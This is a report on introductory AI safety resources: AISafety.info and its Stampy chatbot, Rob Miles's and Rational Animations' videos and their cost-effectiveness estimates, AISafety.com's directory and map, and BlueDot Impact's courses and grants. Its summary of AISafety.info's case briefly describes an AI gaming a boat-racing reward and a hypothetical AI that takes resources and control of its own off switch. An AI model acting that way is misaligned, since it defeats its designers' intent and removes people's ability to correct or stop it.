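# AISafety.info and the other introductions to AI safety

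## What AISafety.info is and what it offers newcomers

AISafety.info is a question-and-answer website about the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos on the subject, founded the site. Volunteers and a few paid editors maintain it. AI safety, the wider field, is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of the work in the field concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The literature is scattered across papers, blogs and forums, and several groups have built introductions to it, including video channels, courses, directories and this site.

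The project is nicknamed Stampy, which was first the name of a bot on Miles's Discord server and is now also the name of the site's chatbot. AISafety.com is a different website, despite the nearly identical address. Its makers describe it as a "list-of-lists" for courses, communities, jobs, funders and organisations (*AISafety.com*).

In March 2026, the AISafety.info home page opened with two headlines saying that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and that it could lead to human extinction. Longterm Wiki's entry *AISafety.info* holds a copy of the page from 20 March. Below the headlines, a link labelled "Wait, AI will do what?" led to a short introduction. Four more links led to articles on the speed of AI progress, why an AI might have goals of its own, how it could defeat humanity in a conflict, and how worried the experts are. The page then offered a link for people who want to help,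 a box for asking the chatbot questions, and sections for deeper reading on predictions, alignment research and AI governance.

### The scope and the argument

AISafety.info covers less than its name suggests. In *What is this site about?* (read in a developer's copy from June 2026), the editors limit the subject in three ways. The danger must be on the scale of human extinction. It must come from future systems that can outsmart people, not from today's systems. And it must arise because an AI acts in ways its designers and users did not intend, which excludes people using an obedient AI to do harm. The editors add that many smaller risks matter too. They want to inform people about extinction risk without advocating any particular policy, and they try to represent all the major positions when researchers disagree, which they say is often.

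The short introduction behind "Wait, AI will do what?" shows how they make the case. In AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety*, as it stood in a developer's copy from April 2025, the argument runs roughly like this:

- Companies are spending billions to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at nearly every mental task, and many insiders expect to succeed within a decade. Such systems could automate AI research itself, so far more capable ones might follow soon after.
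- Nobody writes a modern AI system line by line. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and they do not understand how those numbers produce it. The system may therefore learn a goal other than the intended one. When researchers trained an AI to score highly in the boat-racing game Coast Runners, it circled endlessly to collect power-ups and never finished the course.
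- Mistakes like this are harmless in a game. A superhuman system could do real damage, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. The writers imagine an AI whose only goal is to keep someone supplied with coffee. It ends up securing transport, then farmland, and then its own off switch.
- An AI that had taken control might remove people because they could oppose it. It might also use up what they need to live, much as humans have driven other species to extinction without setting out to.

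The introduction ends with the names of worried scientists and a description of companies and countries racing one another. A longer version, AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety*, covers similar material in four steps and links to a separate article wherever a step needs more support.

The short introduction keeps the promise of neutrality better on policy than on the risk itself. On policy, it reports that a growing group wants to slow or stop AI development, and adds that nobody can yet enforce a pause. On the risk, it gives dissenters two brief clauses (some people think AGI is many decades off, others that we can control it like any other technology) and states flatly that extinction is the most likely result of deploying a misaligned superintelligence. A sceptic would probably want that claim, more than any other, argued at length, but has to go further into the site to find the argument.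 The text was also becoming outdated by April 2025, since the latest AI milestones it gave dates for were from 2023.

In a 2023 funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, the AISafety.info team wrote that the project might backfire if it convinced people that AI will be very powerful without also convincing them that alignment is hard. Those people might decide to help build AI faster.

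### One link for everyone

In early 2023, AISafety.info's team was trying to make it easier to direct people to a good introduction to AI safety. They wrote in *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* that doing this well takes "lots of hard to find knowledge", and that they wanted a single link that would suit a wide range of readers. A May 2023 forum thread, *All AGI safety questions welcome*, calls this a "single point of access" for sceptical newcomers, people who want to learn more, and people already convinced who want to know how their skills could help. The thread's organisers also invited beginners to ask anything, however basic, and planned to reuse the questions and answers on the site. In a separate appeal for feedback on a planned overview video, AISafety.info's team reported hearing from supporters that explaining the risk to friends is tiring and easy to get wrong, and the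 site was meant to give them a link they could text instead.

With so many kinds of reader, a short list of frequently asked questions would leave many of them without an answer, while a long one would make each question hard to find. The team therefore built an interface that shows more questions as the reader uses it. In the 2023 design, the page opened with a few example questions. Clicking one unfolded the answer in place and added related questions, so the list grew only around topics the reader had chosen. Someone who wondered why we can't just turn a misbehaving AI off could pursue that question without going through material on governance. A search box matched questions by meaning as well as by wording, and readers could request an answer that nobody had written yet. Other websites could embed the search box too, according to the project's code page, StampyAI's *Stampy UI*.

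The site hides most of its material, which suits beginners better than other readers. One outside reader was impressed by how much the site held but found the interface "optimized for beginners", so they sorted the answers by subtopic in *aisafety.info, the Table of Content*. The list covers topics from the meaning of "narrow AI" to decision theory and the possible shape of an international treaty. A long section for readers who aren't convinced includes questions such as whether a superintelligence would be wise, or why a religious person should worry. The table now has its own address on the site.

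By March 2026 the front page led with a conclusion and the arguments for it, whereas the 2023 page had led with questions. The newer page gives complete beginners a clearer place to start. It may suit sceptics less well, because they now see the claim before the objection that brought them to the site.

### Who writes the answers

Most of the writing is distillation, the field's word for turning research and long arguments into short, accurate explanations. Each answer is stored in a Google Doc, which visitors can open from the article to leave comments or suggest changes for editors to review. A program then copies the text into Coda, the online database from which the site gets its pages.

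Volunteers did the early work, and in 2023 the team began to pay some writers. The first distillation fellowship offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. Candidates had to contribute as volunteers first, by writing or improving answers and commenting on other people's drafts on Miles's Discord server. The team judged them partly on how useful their feedback was to others. A second fellowship with the same pay ran from July to October 2023.

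AISafety.info used three-day "write-a-thons" to recruit people for the fellowships. It announced the first, with Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, for 16 to 18 June 2023. The four best entries would win $1,000, $600, $300 and $100, and one serious entry drawn at random would win $200. The next fellows would be chosen mainly on their performance at the event. AISafety.info's participant guide let writers take a question from a short list or search for one already in progress, and put their contributions under a permissive licence.

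The third write-a-thon followed in October. In *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon (Oct 6-9th)*, leillustrations and Stampy (2023) invited people who did not know where to start in AI safety or how much time they could give. They called the event "legitimate peripheral participation", meaning that a newcomer can do small but real work at the edge of a project. So newcomers can get into AI safety by writing for the site as well as by reading it.

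Relative newcomers risk making mistakes when they explain a technical field, and review by editors is the main protection. In October 2023, the team opened the site to wider scrutiny in what they called a soft launch. AISafety.info first asked experienced readers to point out where it was factually or logically wrong, "especially in non-obvious ways". It also asked specialists to advise on their own areas.

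At that point 280 answers were live and hundreds more were in draft. The funding application from the same autumn put the number at about 300. No later public count seems to exist, so the site's present size is uncertain, though the project was plainly still active in 2026:

- In January the developers updated the instructions on their code page, as a mirror of StampyAI's page shows.
- On 26 February an article on representation theorems, a technical topic in decision theory, appeared under the site's name in *Your personalised AI Safety research feed*.
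- In March the home page carried a survey in which AISafety.info asked visitors what they had come to do and how far they had succeeded, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- AISafety.com's *Volunteer projects* page, in a copy from March, gave the project's status as active and sought people to suggest changes to articles. The entry was still there in a copy from April.

Active does not mean well staffed. In an undated appeal, AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive*, the team called itself a "skeleton crew".

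### How the chatbot works

Human writers can cover the common questions, but there is a long tail of unusual ones that nobody will get round to. The chatbot is for those. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, in a developer's copy from March 2026, gives the procedure:

1. If the site already has a human-written answer to the question, the chatbot shows that answer.
2. If not, it searches a curated collection of AI safety texts for relevant extracts.
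3. It passes the extracts to a large language model with an instruction to write a summary.
4. It shows the summary along with links to the sources.

The general technique is retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model texts to work from so that it does not have to rely on what it absorbed in training. *AI Safety Chatbot*, the AISafety.info team's account of an early prototype, explains how the search works. Software cuts every document into chunks of fixed size and turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same to the visitor's question and picks the chunks whose numbers are closest. The collection it searches, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, held 14,271 documents in a copy from October 2024, drawn from books, papers, blog posts and the recommended readings of a well-known AI safety course.

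The prototype, which ran on the now very old GPT-3.5, always generated the first answer itself and then suggested human-written articles as follow-ups. The site now puts human-written text first and generates an answer only where the editors have left a gap, which seems a clear improvement for beginners. The prototype also let readers choose among three levels of difficulty, which changed the instructions to the model but not the extracts.

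The team warns that the chatbot sometimes makes things up, and advises visitors on the home page to verify its sources. This is sound advice but hard for a newcomer to follow, because checking a summary against its source may mean reading a research paper. The chatbot also draws on a collection of alignment literature, so it will probably give fuller answers about what alignment researchers think than about what their critics think.

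### Four jobs an introduction can do

Some introductions to AI safety are meant to interest people who were not looking for the subject. Others are meant to explain the main ideas to people who already want to learn about it, teach those ideas in depth, or direct people to jobs, events and groups they could join.

Rational Animations, a YouTube channel of animated films, is probably the best-known resource for catching people's attention. One of its films, whose script is posted as *RA x ControlAI video*, builds on the simple question of what happens if AIs keep getting smarter. AISafety.info is the best-known written reference for explaining AI safety. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs structured courses, is the usual choice for learning in depth. AISafety.com is the main directory of opportunities.

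AISafety.info puts most of its effort into explaining, but its single-link idea means it also does other jobs. Its "Get involved" pages direct people to ways they could help, with separate answers for different backgrounds, such as programmers, social scientists and people who could run operations. The site also goes some way towards teaching in depth, since a persistent reader can get from the basics to current research, though without the timetable, teacher or classmates that a course can provide.

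Attracting attention is the job AISafety.info does least by itself. In 2023, someone asked Steven Kaas, who led the distillation fellows, how the site differed from Miles's YouTube channel. He was somewhat hesitant about the comparison, but said a website can more easily cover many topics, link to the most relevant resources and serve people who prefer text to video. These advantages only help people who have already found the site. To bring readers in, the team planned to follow the soft launch with a full one, using a video for Miles's much larger YouTube audience.

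## The video channels: Robert Miles AI Safety and Rational Animations

AISafety.info grew out of the comments under Rob Miles's YouTube videos. According to Shapira's August 2025 interview, *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Miles began a PhD in AI to become a researcher but dropped out in 2011 to concentrate on explaining AI safety. His first audience came from Computerphile, a popular channel about computer science. He mentioned his own channel, Robert Miles AI Safety, there when he started it, and he thinks it had a thousand subscribers before its videos had a thousand views.

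By November 2023 the channel had 145,000 subscribers and its top video had about 600,000 views, according to AGI Show's *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*. The videos are fairly technical and cover ideas such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.

Miles works slowly. In the podcast interview *AI Safety and Solutions* (Clearer Thinking, 2021), he said that he wants each video to be the best on its subject and that he often abandons videos partway through. Supporters on Patreon and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on catastrophic risks, let him ignore YouTube's pressure to publish regularly. He has therefore made only a small number of careful videos, and many viewers have questions that none of them answers.

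### How the comments became an FAQ

It also bothered Miles that many viewers would have liked to do more but, as he told Clearer Thinking, found no next step and went on with their lives. YouTube comments were a poor place for a conversation. So by May 2021 he had opened a Discord server, a group chat divided into topics, at first only for about a hundred of his Patreon supporters.

Miles gave the server's members the job of answering questions from the comments under his videos. A bot found the questions and posted one to the server every few hours. Members discussed it, agreed on an answer and asked the bot to post it on YouTube. Because the reply would look semi-official, the bot waited until enough members had approved the draft by marking it with a picture of a stamp. The stamps and the bot's name, Stampy, refer to an old Computerphile video about a stamp-collecting AI.

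A member's stamps counted for more if the member had a higher score, which depended on the stamps other people had given to their replies. Because the scores depended on one another, a computer solved for them all at once as a system of linear equations. Google's original PageRank method similarly gave more weight to links from pages that were themselves well linked. Miles anchored the system by fixing his own score at 1. When he stamped someone's replies, he added weight to that person's stamps and, to a lesser degree, to the stamps of people whose replies that person had stamped, so he could pass on his standards without reading every draft.

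The questions collected this way became the starting material for the FAQ. The dates are consistent with this. In its autumn 2023 funding application, AISafety.info credited a community organiser called plex with holding the project together for the previous two and a half years, a period that began at about the time Miles was describing the bot. An FAQ also makes better use of the work, because a reply on YouTube mostly helps one person, while an article can help anyone with the same question and editors can keep improving it.

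The server also became the project's workplace. In October 2023 *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* directed people to Miles's Discord to discuss answers in depth or volunteer as writers and editors. A viewer could therefore go from asking a question under a video to writing answers for the site. Miles planned to be the "quality control manager", with other people leading the writing and the software.

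### Two videos for the website

AISafety.info announced its soft launch on 5 October 2023 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where many readers already knew the subject. A launch video for Miles's subscribers was meant to bring in beginners, but it depended on the quality of the site's writing. In its funding application, the team said one way the project could fail was that the writing might never become good enough for a full launch.

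By January 2025 the team was preparing an overview video for the website's home page. In *Feedback wanted! On script for an upcoming ~12 minute Rob Miles video*, melissasamworth (2025) wrote on the team's behalf that Miles would film it soon and that they wanted two groups to test the script. The first was people who cared about other causes, some of whom had complained that most AI safety material is too technical or too specific. The second was people already worried about AI, who could check the facts and share the script with friends and relatives who weren't convinced. This seems a good way to test an introduction, since specialists are bad at noticing where a beginner gets lost.

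It is unclear whether either video came out. The home page still opened with text in March 2026, which suggests that a film was not the main introduction, though a saved copy of a page can easily lose an embedded video.

It is also uncertain how often Miles's video descriptions link to AISafety.info. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025), a post on how to judge such videos, mentions that Miles's career advice video links to the advising service of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Trazzi gives this link as an example, not a full list, so the video's description may link to AISafety.info too.

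Miles has discussed the project in interviews, though sometimes where a beginner might miss it. In the chapter list for Machine Learning Street Talk's *There is a good chance this kills everyone*, the "AI Safety FAQ project" starts an hour and 58 minutes in. He also sends newcomers to other introductions. *Interview w/ Rob Miles*, a summary of another podcast appearance, includes the AI Safety Fundamentals course among his recommendations, along with a group offering career support and a listing of courses and conferences.

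In August 2025, Miles told Shapira that what people do about AI probably matters more now than the technical questions, though he still finds them more interesting. He was planning videos that explain why claims he keeps hearing are wrong. These would be an obvious place to link to AISafety.info's answers for sceptics.

### Rational Animations

Miles also narrates Rational Animations, a channel that makes animated films. Its main writer, who posts as Writer, has announced films on mechanistic interpretability (working out what the parts of a neural network do) and goal misgeneralisation (when an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere). Other films adapt stories, such as *The King and the Golem*, and some are not about AI.

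Grants have paid for most of the channel's animation. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) found $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the FTX cryptocurrency exchange before its collapse. They added about 10% for other donors and estimated a total of roughly $3.5 million. The channel then told them the true total was $4,395,132.

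One of Rational Animations' partners is ControlAI, a campaign group with an online tool for emailing political representatives about AI risk. Messinger (2025), in *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?*, reports that ControlAI has also supported other creators, including the science channel SciShow. ControlAI's film with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views by September 2025 and asked viewers to take action through the group.

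That ending drew criticism. Writer conceded that a general "what to do" section would probably have aged better, because it would not have relied on one organisation's reputation or on how good one action seemed at the time. But he asked whether the critic had doubts about ControlAI in particular or would have objected to any organisation. A general section could have sent people to an introduction like AISafety.info. An appeal to email a politician suits viewers the film has already persuaded, but is less useful to those who have just become curious and want to know whether the argument is sound.

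The only clear tie between Rational Animations and AISafety.info is Miles, who founded AISafety.info and narrates Rational Animations videos. There is no sign of a formal partnership, and it is unclear whether either regularly links to the other.

### What a dollar buys

With money and attention going into so many channels, it is natural to ask which of them achieve the most. Abramovitch and Austin made an early attempt at an answer, inspired by GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. (Austin is Austin Chen, who posts under his first name.) Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, or QAVM:

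QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the minutes people actually spent watching. The other three are weights that the assessor chooses:

- **Qa, audience quality.** A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1. The weight rises for viewers with more influence, money or talent, or at a turning point in their careers, and usually falls between 1 and 10.
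- **Qf, fidelity.** This covers how important the message is and how well it gets across, with the average Miles video set at 1. If you would trade two minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores 0.5.
- **Qm, alignment of the message.** This runs from −1, for the opposite of what the assessor wants people to hear, to 1, for exactly what the assessor wants.

Abramovitch and Austin divided the total by the cost to get QAVM per dollar. They counted the value of creators' unpaid time as a cost and subtracted any income from advertising and sponsors. When a creator sent no viewing data, they generally assumed that people watch 33% of a video.

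Miles hadn't answered their messages, so both of his figures were estimates. A script that counted his views gave about 31.6 million viewer minutes. For the cost, Abramovitch started from roughly $300,000 in grants over three years, or $100,000 a year, and multiplied by ten years to get $1 million. That makes 31.6 minutes per dollar before any weighting. The study estimates that paying YouTube to promote an existing video yields about 8 minutes per dollar.

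Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and Rational Animations' audience a weight of 4. Miles's fidelity is 1 by definition, so if his alignment is also 1, he gets 31.6 × 12 = 379 QAVM per dollar. With the same viewing and spending but an audience weight of 4, he would get 31.6 × 4 = 126, a third as much.

Rational Animations came eighth. It was also eighth on unweighted minutes per dollar, so its audience weight wasn't the main reason. Abramovitch attributed the low rank to the channel's spending, which he said exceeded that of all the other channels combined. On views alone, the difference from Miles is small. Michael Dickens, commenting on the study, calculated 7 views per dollar for Miles and 5 for Rational Animations. But Miles gets three times the audience weight and at least twice the fidelity weight, since Abramovitch rated every other channel's fidelity at about half of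 Miles's or less. Together these weights multiply Miles's advantage by six or more.

### The dispute over Miles's weight

The weight of 12 came largely from an informal poll. Over three days Abramovitch asked about 50 people questions such as who their favourite AI safety creator was, or which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. This surprised Abramovitch, because other channels have more views.

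Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and was unhappy with the low scores for his own, thought Miles came to mind first mainly because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber. Miles also shows his face, which few of the others do. In Trazzi's view, the people in the poll had found the subject when Miles's channel was almost the only one about it, and a threefold difference between his weight and that of Rational Animations was too large. Abramovitch answered that it was hard to overstate how unanimous the responses were, and that the weight should if anything be higher because Miles could be credited with three careers. He added that Miles's viewers tend to be technical, with many coming from Computerphile, and that the field most wants to reach these people.

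The sample was narrow, however. Abramovitch later said that around 46 of the 50 were people he had met at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, or at a social event called Taco Tuesday. The rest were acquaintances who worked in AI safety. He accepted that this biased the result towards people in San Francisco and people close to the field.

Audience quality is the share of Miles's viewers who go on to do something useful. Even a wider poll of the same kind wouldn't measure this, because it would only record what people who are already interested have watched. The three careers are evidence that his videos can change lives, but they can't be turned into a rate, since nobody knows how many viewers it took to produce them or how many of the three would have found the field anyway. Trazzi's explanation and Abramovitch's could both be true, and the poll can't distinguish between them.

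The factual inputs mattered at least as much as the weight. Four days after publication, Miles replied that his channel's real watch time was 46.4 million minutes. He also put his total funding at only about $300,000, a figure he got from an AI research tool, though he had thought the total was higher. The study had also left out his Computerphile videos, which he estimated add another 97.3 million minutes. The table shows how each correction changes his score, with fidelity and alignment at 1.

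| Figures used for Miles | Minutes per dollar | QAVM per dollar, audience weight 12 | QAVM per dollar, audience weight 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original estimates: 31.6 million minutes, $1 million | 31.6 | 379 | 126 |
| His channel data, same cost | 46.4 | 557 | 186 |
| His channel data, $300,000 | 155 | 1,856 | 619 |
| Computerphile included, $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 | 1,916 |

The second row is probably the fairest to compare with other channels. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the earnings Miles gave up while funding himself, and the study counted unpaid time for everyone. The last row is too generous, because it includes the Computerphile audience but not what Computerphile spent. Another commenter pointed out that some of Miles's grant money had gone to other projects, so the videos would have cost less than his total funding suggests. A score that can rise fifteenfold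 after one reply from the creator is a poor basis for close rankings.

### Minutes or actions

Other critics doubted that viewer minutes were the right measure. Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, although the longer video would produce more viewer minutes (240 million against 200 million). Abramovitch wasn't sure about that case, but would prefer the long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. He said he ultimately wanted engagement, career changes, protests or letters to the government, and he thought longer videos were more likely to lead to them.

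Trazzi responded in his follow-up that, if the goal is action, views should be multiplied by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. He gave the example of a video about emailing representatives by Siliconversations, a small channel. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. The Rational Animations film with ControlAI had about 18 times the views and, from what Trazzi had heard from both organisations, led to many fewer emails. Even if it had led to 2,000, that would have been only one for every 700 views.

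Siliconversations had devoted its whole video to the request, so the difference is weak evidence of which channel explains AI risk better. Trazzi thought counting actions might be short-sighted, since a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years. He preferred to compare videos with the same purpose, whether introducing the subject, prompting action or informing people already in the field.

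None of these scores applies to AISafety.info, because Abramovitch and Austin measured YouTube channels and left website visits for later. Miles's score doesn't carry over to the site either, because a minute spent watching him benefits the site only if the viewer then visits it. Trazzi suggested asking 80,000 Hours whether its traffic rose after Miles linked to it in his careers video. AISafety.info could check its own visitor records in the same way after any video that links to the site.

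## The directory and the courses: AISafety.com, its map and BlueDot Impact

Miles worried that viewers who wanted to do more found no next step. By 2024 there were plenty, including courses, fellowships, local groups and funders, but newcomers often couldn't find the right ones. In May 2024 Søren Elverlin and a team of mostly volunteers launched AISafety.com to gather these options in one place. Elverlin had bought the address in 2017 and ran a long-standing AI safety reading group, according to an April 2026 draft of AISafety.com's *About us*.

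The launch was cheap. Elverlin paid for it himself, the team turned down donations, and much of the content came from lists that other people already kept. *AISafety.com* credits the job listings to 80,000 Hours and the lists of communities, events, training programmes and funders to Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a volunteer group that builds shared online tools for the field.

The early site put a lot of resources in front of visitors at once. The team later redesigned it around a simpler front page that leads to ten others:

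- self-study courses
- local and online communities
- events and training programmes
- funders
- a map of the field
- advisers who offer free calls
- newsletters, podcasts and other media
- projects that need volunteers
- jobs
- a guide to donating

Before the redesign, the team had learned that many regular users knew only one or two of these pages but often found the others useful once they saw them. The new version therefore makes all ten easier to find from the top menu. The team also considered adding a chatbot to match people with opportunities by their goals, skills and location.

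It is unknown whether more people now take a next step. One reader said they felt much more comfortable sending professionals to the new version, which is encouraging but only one opinion.

By April 2026 the project no longer depended on Elverlin's own money. Grants of about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for one full-time and one part-time salary. More than 30 volunteers had helped with development, design and user research. Once a year the core team and some volunteers spend a long weekend improving the site. *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* invited people to one of these weekends in Blackpool, England, and announced a permanent list of recurring training programmes, which should help newcomers who arrive between application rounds.

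### From AISafety.world to the second map

The map is older than the rest of the directory. Hamish introduced the original in 2023, in *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, as an illustrated overview of research groups, blogs, podcasts, YouTube channels, training programmes and funders. Visitors could hover over an item for a short description and click to open its website. Hamish thanked plex, the community organiser who had also held AISafety.info together, for getting the map started. Nonlinear, a nonprofit that supports AI safety projects, had paid for it through a bounty. When a reader asked about future funding, Hamish didn't know of any plans. AED took on maintaining the map.

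The second version is at AISafety.com/map. *Map of AI Safety v2* describes 16 categories, each with its own area on the map, and a "graveyard" for discontinued projects. The same entries appear in a searchable list below the map. One commenter wasn't sure the map was useful but had made a small donation after reading the site's donation guide. Another said the newsletter AI Panic had just used the map in an article, so the map also reaches people who aren't looking for a way into the field.

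In late March 2026 the map had well over 200 entries. AISafety.info came first under "Training and education", described as an accessible guide for newcomers and a project of Rob Miles. BlueDot Impact came next. Most of the other entries in that category, about 40 in all, were research programmes, fellowships and courses that take days or months. AISafety.info is an odd fit there, since anyone can read an answer in a few minutes without applying.

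Miles's channel and Rational Animations were both under "Video", and the entry for Miles called his the most popular AI safety education channel. Another chatbot, AI Risk: Why Care?, was under "Resource". It specialises in hard questions and counterarguments about existential risk. A sceptic might well want to compare it with Stampy, but wouldn't find the two together when browsing by category. The map is probably more useful to someone who has decided to get involved and wants to know who does what than to someone with a first question about AI.

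### Shared people and a shared sponsor

AISafety.com and AISafety.info have different leaders, but several people have worked on both:

- **plex** helped start the original map, volunteered on AISafety.com's launch and received thanks for work on the second map. The April 2026 draft gives plex's role at AISafety.com as "Founder, advisor". In a forum comment, plex listed AISafety.com, AISafety.info and AED's website as products of the same effort.
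- **Melissa Samworth** designed AISafety.com and built the part that visitors see. In January 2025 she posted AISafety.info's appeal for feedback on its video script. She was still responsible for AISafety.com's design in April 2026.
- **Peter Hozák**, who uses the name Aprillion, made the AISafety.info reading guide that AISafety.com embedded at its launch. A visitor to the directory could therefore read introductory material written for the other site.

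The same people also handled some of the recruiting. *Student project for engaging with AI alignment* told students to contact plex for an invitation to Miles's Discord server if they wanted to write questions and answers for Stampy.

Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) connects the two projects more formally, though its role has varied. In a project list from before AISafety.com's launch, AED called both sites "close partner" projects and listed them separately from those it had built or maintained, such as the original map and a directory of AI safety communities. By March 2026, AED's entry on the new map included both sites among the resources it builds and maintains. This may only reflect overlap among the volunteers, and it doesn't mean AED decides what AISafety.info publishes.

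The two projects also share a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro Inc, a charity that holds money for projects without their own legal status. Ashgro hosts AISafety.info, according to the project's donation page, Stampy's AI Safety Info. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Alignment Ecosystem Development* lists Ashgro as the receiving charity for the $91,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave AED in 2025. That grant is close to AISafety.com's reported annual budget and comes from the same fund, so it may well pay AISafety.com's staff.

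A shared sponsor doesn't imply a shared budget, however. Ashgro provides this service to AI safety projects generally, and AISafety.info has made its own appeals for money. The overlap in people matters more, because it makes cooperation easy but also means that one site's recommendation of the other isn't an independent endorsement.

### How BlueDot Impact began

BlueDot Impact began separately, in a discussion group at Cambridge. By late 2020 the group was reading AI safety papers together, but keen newcomers lacked the background to follow them and often didn't return, while experienced members learned little. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to put together a curriculum.

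After a trial with ten leaders of local groups, the Cambridge organisers ran the programme online in summer 2021 for 168 participants. Each week for seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and then met for an hour and a half in groups of about five, with a facilitator leading the discussion. About 120 people attended at least three quarters of the meetings.

The organisers saw a gap between popular introductions, such as Miles's videos, and current research. They compared the situation to telling people that quantum physics is exciting when no university offers a degree in it. They also wanted a single landing page for readings, organisations, jobs and funding. AISafety.com came close to being such a page three years later, though there is no sign that it took the idea from them.

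In 2022 the team behind these courses, then called AGI Safety Fundamentals, founded BlueDot Impact to concentrate on them. It grew out of Cambridge Effective Altruism, a local group in the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. BlueDot Impact announced an alignment course for early 2023, with eight weeks of reading and discussion and a four-week project. The organisers mainly wanted people who could go into technical research, but expected to give a quarter to half of the places to others.

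BlueDot has since become much larger than the other introductions. In November 2026, BlueDot Impact's *About us* listed 400 participants in 2022, 900 in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and more than 10,000 in total by 2026. The organisation had raised $71 million, employed 20 people and planned to grow to 50 within a year.

### What the courses involve

In November 2026 BlueDot Impact offered four main courses: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. Each was free and took 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Most people started with AGI Strategy. Complete beginners could take a free 90-minute course first.

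The technical course takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others for a two-hour video discussion led by an AI safety expert. The course covers ways to train models to behave as intended, work out what happens inside them, test them for dangerous behaviour and limit the harm they could do if they misbehaved.

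BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course is aimed at researchers, engineers and promising people early in their careers, but BlueDot tells anyone who doesn't quite fit these descriptions to apply anyway. Applicants should already know roughly how language models are trained, and BlueDot also has a two-hour course on this. Its description of the course doesn't give a current acceptance rate. In 2022 BlueDot made 342 offers from 450 applications for its alignment course, or about three in four, but that rate is a poor guide to selection now.

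BlueDot continues selecting people during the course, looking for participants with high potential and introducing them to employers and to the people who run fellowships. It calls this a "talent pipeline", and the term seems fair. BlueDot mainly wants to find people who will work on the problem, while AISafety.info tries to help anyone understand the argument, whether or not they ever work on it.

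### How many graduates find work in the field

According to BlueDot's home page in November 2026, 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. The page doesn't explain how BlueDot collected the figure, which graduates it covers or what makes a role impactful.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's technical course page, which says that hundreds of the people BlueDot has trained now work on making AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500. Perhaps the 25% applies only to recent graduates, or "impactful roles" includes other kinds of work, such as biosecurity, but outsiders can't tell without a definition.

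BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course*, an older and much clearer analysis from June 2024, compared what the 342 people offered places were doing when they applied with what they were doing two years later. BlueDot took the earlier information from application forms and the later information from LinkedIn, personal websites, blogs and a January 2024 survey of alumni.

By this count, the number working on AI safety rose from 18 to 123, or about 36% of the group. But 85 of the extra 105 people had wanted to enter the field before they took the course. BlueDot thinks it helped these 85 get there sooner or do better work, which is plausible but hard to measure. The other 20 had applied with different career plans or none.

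Those 20 are the best evidence that the course changed what people did. BlueDot estimates in its conclusion that all 20 would not be working on AI safety without the course, though earlier in the analysis it says "most of the 20". If the higher estimate is right, the course redirected about 6% of the people offered places. At BlueDot's reported cost of £440 per student, that is about £7,500 for each new person in the field, even if the course did nothing for anyone else.

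That would be a very good result, but there was no comparison group, and some of the 20 might have changed careers anyway as AI became more prominent between 2022 and 2024. BlueDot also judged its own course, and people who had moved into AI safety may have been more likely to answer the survey. One reader objected that working on AI safety isn't the same as having an impact. Still, unlike the 25% figure, the analysis is at least an attempt to estimate counterfactual influence, the difference between what people did and what they would have done without the course.

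### From teaching to grants

In 2026 BlueDot also became a significant funder. Its first 77 small grants totaled just over $50,000 and went mostly to course participants and facilitators, according to BlueDot Impact's *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*. Many were a few hundred dollars for the computing needed to test or train AI models. BlueDot then raised the limit to $10,000 and began funding a wider range of projects, including events.

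By November the limit for these Rapid Grants was $20,000. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists three larger types as well, each worth $20,000 to $200,000:

| Grant | Purpose | Awarded by November 2026 | Number | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rapid | A project, event or test of an idea | $4.3 million | 1,359 | $3,200 |
| Career Transition | Moving full-time into the field | $5.3 million | 84 | $63,000 |
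| Media | Journalism, writing and other media | $803,000 | 11 | $73,000 |
| Seed | A new project or organisation | $1.5 million | 19 | $79,000 |

BlueDot Impact's career grants could matter a great deal to someone who has finished an introduction and can't afford to leave a job. Applicants no longer need any connection with BlueDot's courses. *Career Transition Grants* asks them what the money would change, such as whether they could start sooner or work full-time. This is a useful question because some people would make the move without a grant.

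BlueDot's Media Grants are open to writers and creators who help people understand AI risk, so in principle it could pay for introductions that bring it new students. There is no evidence that it has funded AISafety.info, Miles or Rational Animations this way.

### Which sites link to which

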